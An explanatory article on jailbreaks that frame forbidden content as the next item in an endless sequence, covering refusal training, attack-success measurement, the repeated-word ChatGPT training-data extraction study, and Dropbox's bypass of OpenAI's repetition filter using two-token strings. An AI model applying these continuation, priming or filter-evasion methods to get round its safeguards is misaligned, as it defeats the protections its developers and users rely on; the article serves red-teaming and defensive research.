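# Jailbreaks that ask a language model to continue an endless sequence

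## Text continuation, refusal and the endless-sequence prompt

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safety training taught it to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on role play or disguised wording. Others present the unwanted content as the next entry in a sequence already under way, such as a count, an alphabetical list or a repeated word. Some of these sequences have no last item, so the request has no obvious end. Researchers have published little on this exact framing, and most of the evidence comes from related techniques, such as long runs of examples and cues to keep writing.

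### How a model continues text, and how it stops

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," nearly all the probability goes to "Thursday", because the training text contains that order many times over. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

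P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A language model's vocabulary includes an end marker, which the model generates like any other token. Generation continues from the prompt until the marker appears or the text reaches a maximum length, as *Large Language Models* (2026) describes mathematically. Chat users do not normally see the marker. In sample code for its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tells programmers to leave it out when they parse a reply.

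*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the marker's probability an exact meaning. For a text y,

P(end | y) = P(the text is exactly y) / P(the text begins with y).

Suppose that 100 training texts begin with the seven days of the week and that 80 of them end after "Sunday". An ideal model then gives the end marker a probability of 0.8 after "Sunday". When a text counts upwards, the end marker stays improbable at every step, because few of the texts that reach a given number, such as "seven" or "eight", stop there.

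Training treats the end marker like any other token. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) expresses the stopping rule as a margin, which is the end marker's score minus the highest score of any other token. The model continues while the margin is zero or less and stops once it turns positive. (Chat systems often draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, in which case a higher score only makes stopping more likely.) Dräger trained small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's chat models, to copy eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. The networks' internal state encoded the number of steps left. When Dräger shifted that state to match one copy fewer, the networks stopped a copy early and got the whole shortened output right in 94.4% of new sequences. These networks stopped by counting down from a known total. An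 endless sequence has no such total, but the experiment was small, and it is a guess whether this matters in a large chat model.

### From text predictor to assistant

A raw text predictor makes a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people or another model compare responses to the same request, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate model to the comparisons and uses its scores as a reward, while direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons. If the preferred response to a harmful request is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that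 such a model is trained for language modelling, instruction following and safety, and that these objectives can conflict.

A refusal is still a continuation of text. Suppose a developer has used training of this kind to teach a model never to name a colour. When asked what colour a ripe lemon is, the model replies that it cannot discuss colours, because training has made that opening more likely than "Yellow". The training need not have removed the association between lemons and yellow. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) see a basic tension between the model's tendency to continue the input coherently and the training that redirects it to declining. They add that this training often achieves only shallow alignment, meaning that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a response.

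The provider's content policy is a document that lists forbidden uses. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) drew eight prohibited scenarios from OpenAI's policy at the time, including illegal activities, privacy violations and political campaigning. Trained refusal only approximates such a list. External filters are separate software that checks the prompt or the response. Output classifiers, for example, can stop a response while the model is still writing it.

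These layers do not always agree, and tests can fail to distinguish them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten prompts about political activities in a published set of supposedly harmful test prompts. Answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly permitted, so a model could "fail" on those two while following the policy. In the colour example, the policy is the sentence that forbids colour names, and the refusal is what the model learned from it. A crude filter might use a list of colour words and block any response containing "yellow". It would catch the word however the user obtained it, but it would miss "the shade of a canary". A prompt can also get past the training and still have its response blocked by the filter, and a user who sees only a blocked reply may not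 know whether the training or the filter stopped it.

### The sequence-continuation prompt and its forms

A sequence-continuation prompt presents the wanted content as the next items in a sequence that has already begun. For example, a user might give the colour-shy model the start of a list, "A is for apron, a garment for cooks; B is for bucket, a container with a handle", and ask it to carry on to Z. The request does not mention colour, but "lemon, a sour yellow fruit" would be a natural entry for L, and the word "yellow" breaks the rule.

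Liu and colleagues sorted 78 jailbreak prompts from 2023 into ten patterns, including text continuation. They placed it in a group called attention shifting, where the prompt changes the task from answering a question to constructing a passage. This group accounted for 6.41% of the prompts. Their scheme has no separate categories for counts, alphabetical lists or repetition. A newer taxonomy in Damianakis and Psounis's *SoK* (2026) includes a class called Output Coercion for text that constrains a response's opening, format or length. A demand to keep to a pattern fits that description.

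They study prompt injection, which they distinguish from jailbreaking. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while an injection overrides instructions from an application or its user. If the ban on colours appeared only in a shopping app's instructions, the same A-to-Z list would be an injection, if it was an attack at all.

Counting, alphabetical lists and plain repetition deserve separate treatment because they leave the model different amounts to fill in. In a count, each number determines the next, so 8 follows 7. If each number has an entry, as in "1. kettle, 2. ladder", the pattern also sets the format, a number and then a household object, but leaves the choice of object and the length open. A count with nothing after the numbers leaves the model no content to supply, so the model could produce a colour only if it stopped counting.

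In an alphabetical list, the letter marks each entry's position and also restricts the entry, so the object at L must begin with L. The existing items set the format, here an object and a short description, and the model supplies both. The list has 26 places, so it ends unless the prompt restarts the alphabet or extends it with double letters. Results on alphabetical lists are therefore relevant to endless sequences only when the prompt extends the list in some such way.

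Repetition leaves the model the fewest choices. When a model repeats "lamp", the pattern determines each next item, there is no index or description to write, and only the stopping point is undetermined. Anything of interest has to come from a departure from the pattern. Researchers call one such departure divergence, in which a chat model lapses from its assistant style into raw text continuation after long repetition. This makes repetition an awkward source of evidence about lists, because the colour in the alphabetical example appears when the model follows the pattern, but it could appear after a long run of "lamp" only if the model had stopped following it.

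### What endlessness might add

The lack of an end may add nothing to the jailbreak. An endless count shares most of its features with an ordinary list, and those features may account for the whole effect. The explanations below for why endlessness might matter are hypotheses, and none of the studies cited for them tested an endless jailbreak.

The lack of an end may make a refusal less likely. After Z, or after Sunday, the end marker becomes probable, and the end of a list is also a natural place for the model to add a caution or decline to go further. Counting has no such place, so a refusal partway through has to compete with a very probable next item. Some research has found problems with how models learn to stop. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that training networks to predict the end marker made them worse at producing outputs longer than those in their training,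 because their internal states tracked length in a way that did not carry over to longer outputs. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes a related failure in models that write captions for images. After tuning on longer captions, they often kept writing once they had covered everything relevant, partly because the end marker had become less probable. Neither finding concerns refusals, and real systems cut off every response at some maximum length.

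A longer list also gives the model more chances to slip. If each entry in the colour list had an independent 2% chance of naming a colour, the chance of at least one slip over 26 entries would be 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%. The 2% is invented, and independence is doubtful because an entry that names or omits a colour may make later entries more likely to do the same.

An endless-sequence prompt may also avoid refusal because it names a format and not a topic. "What colour is a lemon?" mentions colour, the subject that the model learned to decline, while "carry on the list" does not. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model building a passage may reveal prohibited answers implicitly. But a prompt that names no topic gives the model no particular reason to produce forbidden content, since twenty-six entries without a single colour would satisfy the request. To steer the list, the user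 has to introduce the topic somehow, most obviously through the items already on the page ("A is for avocado, a green fruit"), and a trained refusal or a filter can then react to it.

Separating these explanations would require comparing the same list with and without a stated end, keeping the number of items equal. In the most closely related study, Deng and colleagues moved a continuation cue within the prompt and tested two models of about seven billion parameters, but they did not vary whether the text had an end.

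### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. With n requests and up to K attempts at each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

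ASR = (number of requests with at least one attempt that the judge scores as a success) / n.

Both the judge and K can change the result a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small open models with attacks that translate a request into a less common language. Keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses merely translated the request back into English. Keyword matching would make the same mistake with the colour list. It would count a reply that runs from "candle" to "zip" and never names a colour as a success, because the reply contains no refusal.

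More careful judges also disagree with one another. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them on identical outputs. For 520 responses from Llama-3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one classifier, 7.7% according to another and 5.0% according to a human annotator. The classifiers also disagreed about whether Llama-3 was safer than Llama-2, although the first classifier's gap between the models was not statistically significant after correction. The first classifier missed many fake-news responses, while the second flagged refusals of bomb-making requests, apparently because they mentioned bombs.

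Using one judge throughout does not fully solve the problem. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. Those figures follow if the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one system and 76% and 16% on the other.

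The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two methods with success rates of 89% and 31%, in which the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

A long list raises the same issue inside a single response. If one of 26 entries is a yellow lemon, the success rate is 100% when the researcher scores the list as a whole and about 4% when the researcher scores each entry.

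## Reports from users and deployed systems

By early 2023, ChatGPT users were sharing jailbreak prompts on dedicated websites. Researchers have since sorted thousands of jailbreak and injection prompts by technique, and some of their categories cover requests to continue a text or a pattern. In the best-documented failure of this kind in a commercial product, also in 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually began to reproduce its training data. The restricted content it produced was memorised text, some of it personal, rather than dangerous instructions.

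### Continuation prompts in collections

Liu and colleagues took their 78 prompts from a website that collected jailbreaks for ChatGPT, with a cut-off of 27 April 2023. Three of the researchers labelled the prompts independently and then resolved disagreements. They grouped the ten patterns into three types: attention shifting, which includes text continuation; pretending, in which the prompt sets up a role or a scene; and privilege escalation, in which the user claims to switch on an unrestricted mode. A prompt could carry several labels, and about 97% of the prompts involved pretending.

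To measure success, the researchers wrote five questions for each of their eight prohibited scenarios. They combined every question with every jailbreak prompt, ran each combination five times on GPT-3.5 and five times on GPT-4, and judged the answers by hand. Text continuation succeeded in 479 of 600 attempts, or 79.8%. Seven of the other nine patterns had higher success rates, up to 93.5%. Prompts that asked the model to run a program had the lowest, at 69.0%.

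The 79.8% is based on 600 attempts, which amount to only three prompts on one model, because each prompt was tried 200 times per model (40 questions, five times each). That model was evidently GPT-3.5, because in most of the restricted scenarios the role-play prompts alone had more successes than all 78 prompts combined had on GPT-4.

A quarter of the attempts also concerned political campaigning or high-risk government decisions, which Liu and colleagues found OpenAI did not restrict. Without those attempts, the success rate falls to 329 of 450, or 73%, compared with 83% for all 78 prompts on GPT-3.5. The 73% depends heavily on one weak prompt. For six of the 30 remaining questions, the reported mean and spread show that two of the three prompts succeeded in all five attempts and the third in none.

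At least two of the three text continuation prompts also set up a role or a scene, since only one prompt in the attention-shifting group did not use pretending. The role may account for much of their effect. The text to be continued was meant to be a story, which has little in common with a count or an alphabetical list. The printed prompt closest to a sequence asks the model to guess the output of a short program that keeps extending its own text, but that program stops after a fixed number of rounds.

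People also tend to share prompts that worked, so a collection of shared prompts will overstate how often such attempts succeed. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal in two prompt-injection competitions whose organisers kept the failures too. The competitors faced different tasks and live defences, so selection explains only part of the gap between this figure and the success rate of shared prompts.

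Their own taxonomy, from October 2026, is much finer than the 2023 scheme, with six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques, and it lists continuation separately. Its Output Coercion class includes response priming, in which the prompt dictates how the reply, or the reasoning before it, begins. Two sub-techniques of response priming are close to a sequence-continuation prompt. In seeded continuation, the user supplies the first words and asks for the rest. For the model that has learned never to name a colour, the seed might be "A ripe lemon is". In pattern continuation, the user sets up a pattern with a gap at the end, such as "grass: green; snow: white; lemon:".

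Similar prompts can fall into different classes under this scheme. Damianakis and Psounis classify a prompt as Instruction Manipulation if it gives complete examples followed by a new request, but as Structural Spoofing if the examples are invented exchanges between a user and an assistant, because the text then imitates a real conversation. Counting only one class would therefore miss many prompts that rely on an established pattern.

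Damianakis and Psounis curated a set of 4,663 attack templates, of which 391 constrained the form of the response. Only three of those 391 belonged to no other class. Most of this overlap follows from the labelling rules, which count any plain command as Instruction Manipulation and gave 99.2% of the templates that label. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that a demand to keep to a pattern rarely works alone. The 391 also include templates that forbid a refusal or demand a fixed format. The set covers prompt injection and leaves out dedicated collections of jailbreaks, so its counts don't show how common continuation is among jailbreaks or how often it succeeds.

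Neither Liu and colleagues nor Damianakis and Psounis describe a dated, first-hand case of a jailbreak built on an endless count or an extended alphabetical list, and nor do the researchers and journalists who wrote about ChatGPT's repeated-word failure. Such prompts may well circulate among users, but a screenshot of one that worked would establish little by itself. A useful report would give the date, the model version, the full exchange and the number of failed attempts. It would also include the same model's response to a plain request for the same content, because if the model answers that too, the list did not bypass a refusal.

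### One word, repeated without end

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, set out to measure how much training data an outsider can recover from a language model. Models memorise some of the passages they are trained on. The researchers called a passage extractable if someone with no access to the training data could find a prompt that made the model output it word for word.

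Getting a raw text predictor to reproduce its training data is fairly easy. When the researchers gave such models random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and let them continue, between roughly 0.03% and 1.4% of the output tokens belonged to copied passages. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, seemed far safer. When they asked it to repeat random snippets and continue, only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to copied passages. The rate was about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that wasn't trained for conversation.

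Nasr and colleagues saw two obstacles in the chat model. The first was the chat format. Software wraps the user's text in a conversational turn and then starts a new turn for the assistant, so the model always begins a fresh reply instead of continuing from the user's last word. The second was the model's training, which could lead it to evade a request to continue text. As an example, they gave ChatGPT an unfinished sentence about the number of people who work for the BBC and asked it to write out the sentence and continue it. ChatGPT apologised and replied that the user had not provided complete information, although the researchers later showed that the model had memorised the passage.

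On 11 July 2023 they found that asking the model to repeat a single word forever did work. The model repeated the word for a while, then diverged into unrelated text in the style of ordinary web pages. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction reproduced training data verbatim. With this request, the model output memorised text about 150 times as often as with the random snippets, and about three times as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

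The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in fees. The longest, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long, and several hundred exceeded 1,000. The recovered text included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code, the abstract of a *Nature* paper, an exact bitcoin address and the personal details of dozens of people. Some passages were sequences, such as runs of dates and an alphabetical list of countries, but these appeared only in the output, not in the prompt.

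OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers could not look the passages up in it. Instead, they merged four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte substitute and indexed it with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the characters that follow. A program can find any string in this list by repeatedly halving the section it has to search. The researchers counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, appeared verbatim in the merged collection.

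The researchers set the threshold by checking how long coincidental matches could be. They found no overlap of more than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, in news articles written after the creation of RedPajama, one of the four collections, and they doubled that length to be safe. They also excluded strings with little variety, such as repeated spaces or lists of numbers, so they would never count the numbers from one to a hundred as memorised, even if the model had copied them from a web page.

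This method gives a lower bound on memorisation because it misses near-copies and any text that OpenAI used but the four collections lacked. The evidence is also indirect, since a match proves only that the passage was on the web. But a run of 50 identical tokens is very unlikely to arise by chance, and thousands of such runs are hard to explain except by memorisation.

Nasr and colleagues report that by early August 2023 several independent researchers had found that repetition made ChatGPT produce strange text, and at least one had posted about it. None of them realised that some of the text was training data, and at first Nasr and colleagues didn't either. A user can document that a chat model has started to produce odd text, but identifying the text may take a large index of the web and weeks of computing.

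Whether this was a jailbreak is debatable. The term applies only if OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such content. OpenAI had written that GPT-4 had learned to refuse certain requests, including attempts to extract training data, but Nasr and colleagues had little information about gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers also had only loose control over the output, whereas someone using an ordinary jailbreak usually wants the answer to a particular question. Words connected with literature tended to produce text from novels and poems, and sexual words produced explicit material, but the technique offered no way to request a particular passage.

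The case also provides little evidence about whether it mattered that the request was endless. Nasr and colleagues report in a footnote that they could cause divergence without asking for endless repetition, and that it often began early enough that a finite request would have sufficed. This is evidence that "forever" was not essential. But they give no rates in the footnote, so the word may still have made divergence more frequent, perhaps just by keeping the model repeating for longer. A direct test would compare requests for "forever" with requests for a stated number of repetitions, using the same repeated words and the same limit on reply length.

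### Filters, warnings and a timeout

Nasr and colleagues reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing in November. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's response comes from *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), an account of security research at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products.

Dropbox encountered a related problem before the paper appeared. In April 2023, its engineers found that long runs of repeated characters in user-supplied text could make OpenAI's models ignore the surrounding instructions, and in October they traced the effect to repeated tokens. In one test, they repeated an ordinary word many times between two simple questions, without asking the model to repeat anything. GPT-3.5 skipped the first question, then repeated a short sentence until it reached its token limit.

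OpenAI's first known countermeasure was a filter that rejected prompts containing many copies of the same token. Breitenbach and Wood say in one passage that the filter began after the paper's publication, and in another that it was in place by the time of publication. The earliest rejection they show is from 4 January 2024.

A user can paste a long repetition into the prompt or ask the model to write one. A filter that counts repeated words in the prompt would miss the second approach, because the request need contain the word only once. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that, after the paper came out, ChatGPT began to flag requests to repeat specific words "forever" as violations of its terms of service and content policy.

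The 404 Media report is good evidence that OpenAI had begun to treat the wording as a problem. It is weaker evidence about the model's own behavior, because a warning can come from separate software. A warning about terms of service also does not show that the output would have been harmful, and most people who ask a chatbot to write "lamp" forever would get only the repeated word.

Dropbox soon found a gap in the filter. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer string may take two. Repeating a two-token string gives the sequence A, B, A, B, in which no token follows itself. On 8 January 2024, a repeated two-token string passed the filter, and GPT-3.5 responded with text from the online documentation of a software tool. On 9 January, another such string led GPT-4 to produce a passage from the Book of Genesis.

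Breitenbach and Wood had weaker evidence of memorisation than Nasr and colleagues. In the software example, they list four sentences with matching stretches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens. These 112 tokens are unlikely to match by chance, but no single stretch reaches the 50 tokens that Nasr and colleagues required. The Genesis passage closely matched a 2016 edition of the English Standard Version but was not identical, and it did not appear every time. A model can also recite a famous text when working normally, though Breitenbach and Wood report that they could not get this version of the passage by asking GPT-4 to quote the verses directly.

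They reported their findings to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed that both the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results were training data extraction. This is stronger evidence than the text matches alone, because OpenAI can inspect its own data. By 29 January the filter also rejected prompts with repeated multi-token strings.

The first filter blocked prompts but did not fix the underlying failure. Four days after Dropbox recorded the filter working, a string it did not detect triggered the failure again.

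Dropbox also found a failure that clearly depended on the sequence having no end, although it produced no restricted content. On 12 January its engineers asked a version of GPT-4 to repeat a two-word phrase forever. The connection timed out after ten minutes. In a second attempt they saved the output as it arrived and found that the model had filled about a third of its 32,000-token window with the phrase, which suggests that the full reply would have taken around half an hour. GPT-4 did what the prompt asked, but a short request had tied up an expensive machine. Breitenbach and Wood warned that an attacker could use many such requests to overload a service.

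When they repeated the request on 29 January, OpenAI's server stopped it and returned a message recommending a lower limit on reply length. OpenAI did not confirm that the long running time was a bug. This timeout makes every reply finite, but it is a poor defence against leaks that happen before it takes effect.

### Later tests on other models

The 2023 paper described the problem as specific to gpt-3.5-turbo among the production models tested. A peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), revised that claim. It defines divergence more exactly, as when a model first carries out a repetitive task correctly, then departs from it but keeps writing. By that definition, all 12 open models tested diverged, at very different rates, and so did Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

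Divergence seldom led to a leak in these models. Two Pythia models diverged into memorised text in less than 0.05% of cases, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in less than 0.14%. Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 replies, but only 0.35% of the tokens in the divergent replies were memorised, and they came from 23 documents. ChatGPT leaked far more than the other models. The results section now gives the number of passages recovered from it as 27,171, although the introduction still gives the older figure of "more than 10,000".

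The 44% is the share of replies in which Gemini broke off the repetition, while the 0.35% measures the leak as a share of the tokens in those replies. Neither is an attack success rate, because the researchers did not give Gemini a set of harmful requests to answer or refuse. A headline that Gemini "failed 44% of the time" would be badly misleading about the leak.

An automated tool found what looked like a phone number or an email address in 1,455 (9.5%) of 15,309 divergent replies from ChatGPT. A separate tool gave 133 replies a toxicity score above 50%. The researchers caution that neither tool is fully reliable, and a phone number may be a company's published contact line. Still, the rate of apparent contact details is high for a model that had appeared to memorise almost nothing.

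In this version, the amount of memorised text extracted also depended on which word ChatGPT had to repeat, although every request was equally endless. Something about the word itself therefore mattered, and later experiments inside models have examined what. The researchers also extracted memorised text without any repetition, by using OpenAI's fine-tuning service to retrain gpt-3.5-turbo on memorised passages until it completed text instead of chatting. The retrained model produced memorised text at nearly six times the rate of the repeated-word technique. Repetition was therefore only one way to get the model to drop its chat style.

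Published accounts conflict on whether the divergence technique worked on GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues write in the 2025 version that it worked on gpt-3.5-turbo but not on GPT-4, whereas Dropbox claimed to have extracted training data from GPT-4, and OpenAI confirmed it. The prompts may explain the difference, since Dropbox repeated a two-token phrase and Nasr and colleagues repeated a single word. The standard of proof may also explain it, because a near-match with a Bible passage would not count under a rule that requires 50 identical tokens. The safest reading is that GPT-4 could diverge under some repeated inputs, but nobody showed it leaking training data on the scale of gpt-3.5-turbo.

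Nasr and colleagues report that their specific technique no longer works but that divergence remains a problem. *Non-Halting Queries* (Hammouri, Derya and Sunar, 2024) reports that developers had already hardened chat models against direct requests for infinite repetition, but that less direct methods still got many models to produce endless output. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash diverged from repeating a word, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating it. The study did not try to extract training data from either model.

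The GPT-5-mini result resembles what Dropbox saw when GPT-4 repeated a phrase until the connection closed. In both cases the model produced only the repeated pattern. A model may keep repeating because it was trained differently, because the prompt was less effective, or because it reached its length limit before departing from the pattern, so a single case doesn't show that better training was the reason. An endless list would be a different test because the model has to fill a gap at each step.

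## Theories of why a pattern can outweigh refusal

Suppose the colour-shy model has reached L in its alphabetical list. It could write "ladder, a frame with rungs" or "lemon, a sour yellow fruit", or it could stop and decline. Four explanations may help account for which it does. Three come from research on other jailbreaks or on in-context learning, and the fourth is ordinary probability arithmetic, so applying them to endless lists is inference. They can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

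### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues describe two ways safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where safety training conflicts with the model's other training. An attacker can exploit this conflict by first asking for something harmless. The model complies because its training penalised refusing harmless requests. After that, a refusal is an unlikely continuation of the text, so the language modelling objective pushes the model to continue.

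"Carry on to Z" is a harmless instruction of this kind. By the time the reply reaches L, it contains eleven entries that follow the pattern, and few texts stop partway through an alphabet to apologise. But "ladder" would satisfy every objective, because it continues the alphabet without naming a colour. The objectives conflict only if a colour is hard to avoid, for example because every earlier entry has named a fruit and its colour.

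Mismatched generalisation arises instead because pretraining, the initial training on general text, covers far more kinds of writing than safety training does. A model can therefore learn to handle a format in which it has never seen a refusal. Wei and colleagues give encoded text and unusual output formats as examples. The developer of the colour-shy model may have trained it to decline questions about lemons without including any alphabetical lists. In that case the list doesn't trigger a refusal, so there is none for it to overpower.

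The two failures need different remedies. A developer could reduce the mismatch by adding lists to the safety training. The objectives would still compete, because a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback also penalises the model for drifting too far from the original text predictor. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. GPT-4 could follow instructions in an encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read, but it applied fewer safeguards to them than to plain English.

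The researchers tested competing objectives in 2023 by asking models to begin their replies with set words. GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests when the words implied agreement and 6% when they were a neutral greeting. The wording evidently mattered, but the difference is about five requests, and Claude v1.3 answered none in either condition.

The main objection is that both ideas fit almost any result. If the model responds with a colour, we can say the pattern outweighed safety training, and if it refuses, we can say the opposite. Neither idea includes a way to measure the two strengths beforehand. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they had only "indirect confirmation", because they could not inspect the commercial models. However, they used the two ideas to design new jailbreaks, and the best of these also worked on 317 requests they had not seen while designing them. This is better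 evidence than explaining old results, but it shows that the ideas are useful for finding weaknesses, not that they describe what happens inside a model.

### A pattern as evidence

A second explanation starts from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suggest that models gain this ability because ordinary documents are consistent. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from. The same skill lets it continue a list of names and nationalities, although few real documents look like that.

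Bayes' rule describes how such an inference should proceed. With two hypotheses about the text and items that are independent under each,

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for item 1 × … × ratio for item n,

where the ratio for an item is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

For the colour list, one hypothesis might be that the entries mention colours freely, and the other that they mostly avoid them. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 99 in favour of a colourful list, and that each entry the user supplies, such as "A is for avocado, a green fruit", is twice as likely in a colourful list. The probability of a colourful list is then about 7% after three entries, 39% after six, 56% after seven and 91% after ten. These illustrative figures follow the typical S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

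The content of the items matters more than their number. "A is for apron" is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so its ratio is close to 1, and a thousand such entries would leave the odds at 1 to 99. The same is true of a bare count. An entry that conspicuously avoids a colour, such as "avocado, a fruit with a large stone", would lower the odds. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) proposes a defence based on this principle that adds harmless examples to the input as counter-evidence.

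On this view, refusal training may only lower the prior odds. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. In the colour illustration, training that cut the prior odds tenfold, to 1 to 990, would delay the crossover only from the seventh item to the tenth.

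In small models that Arora and colleagues trained on artificial data, direct preference optimisation changed both the prior and the probabilities the models gave to examples of each task. Training of that kind could lower the ratios as well as the starting odds.

A constant ratio of 2 is also too simple. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the evidence as growing more slowly than the number of items, N:

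log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the log of the prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the effect of each additional item shrinks. If α were 0.5 in the colour illustration and the first item still doubled the odds, the crossover would come at about the 44th item instead of the seventh. The researchers gave models of seven to nine billion parameters up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers in the style of a particular personality. For one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on data not used to fit the formula.

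These calculations cover only items that the user supplies. On an endless list the model writes most of the items itself, and for an exact Bayesian learner its own output is not new evidence. Suppose the list is equally likely to be colourful or plain, and a colour appears in 80% of entries in a colourful list and 40% in a plain one. The learner's next entry then has a 60% chance of naming a colour. If it does, the probability of a colourful list rises to 67%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 25%. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average exactly 50%. Individual lists may become more or less colourful as they go on, but the average across many lists stays the same, which statisticians call the martingale property.

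This property is also the basis of the main objection to the Bayesian explanation. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), a study of language models in predictive modelling, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) found evidence that language models violate the martingale property and argued that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. Another difficulty is that, in Xie and colleagues' own experiments on artificial data, rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10% to 40%, whereas a simple product of ratios gives the same answer in any order.

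Supporters can reply that the theory only needs to be a good approximation. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, and they found that other curves fitted their data equally well. But when they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the artificial data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve had the lowest error, at 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the next best.

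This reply works better for lists in the prompt than for endless ones. If a model treats its own entries as new evidence, a long list could drift towards colours or away from them, and the Bayesian arithmetic would not account for that drift.

### Refusal at the start of a response

A third explanation is shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that two chat models began more than 96% of their replies to 330 harmful requests with a stock refusal phrase. The researchers then started the replies of the corresponding base models, which had no safety training, with refusal phrases. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A model can therefore appear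 safe even if training changes little more than how its replies begin.

To find out whether training had done that, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model on the same harmful answers. At every position in an answer they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)],

where p is the chat model's probability, q is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so the chat models had changed most at the start of a reply.

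Qi and colleagues trace this to training, which provides little guidance about what to do in the middle of a reply. People who write example refusals put them at the beginning, since it would be odd to give half of a harmful answer and then decline. In reinforcement learning, a model that always declines at once never produces the rest of the harmful answer, so it is never penalized for it.

If each entry in the colour list takes about ten tokens, the entry for L starts roughly 110 tokens into the reply. By then the model has passed the point where refusal was most likely, and it had nothing to refuse there because "apron" breaks no rule. This explanation goes further than the evidence. Qi and colleagues gave chat models the opening tokens of harmful answers, and the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as the openings grew longer. A harmless opening about aprons may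 leave the model more ready to decline when a lemon comes up than a harmful one would.

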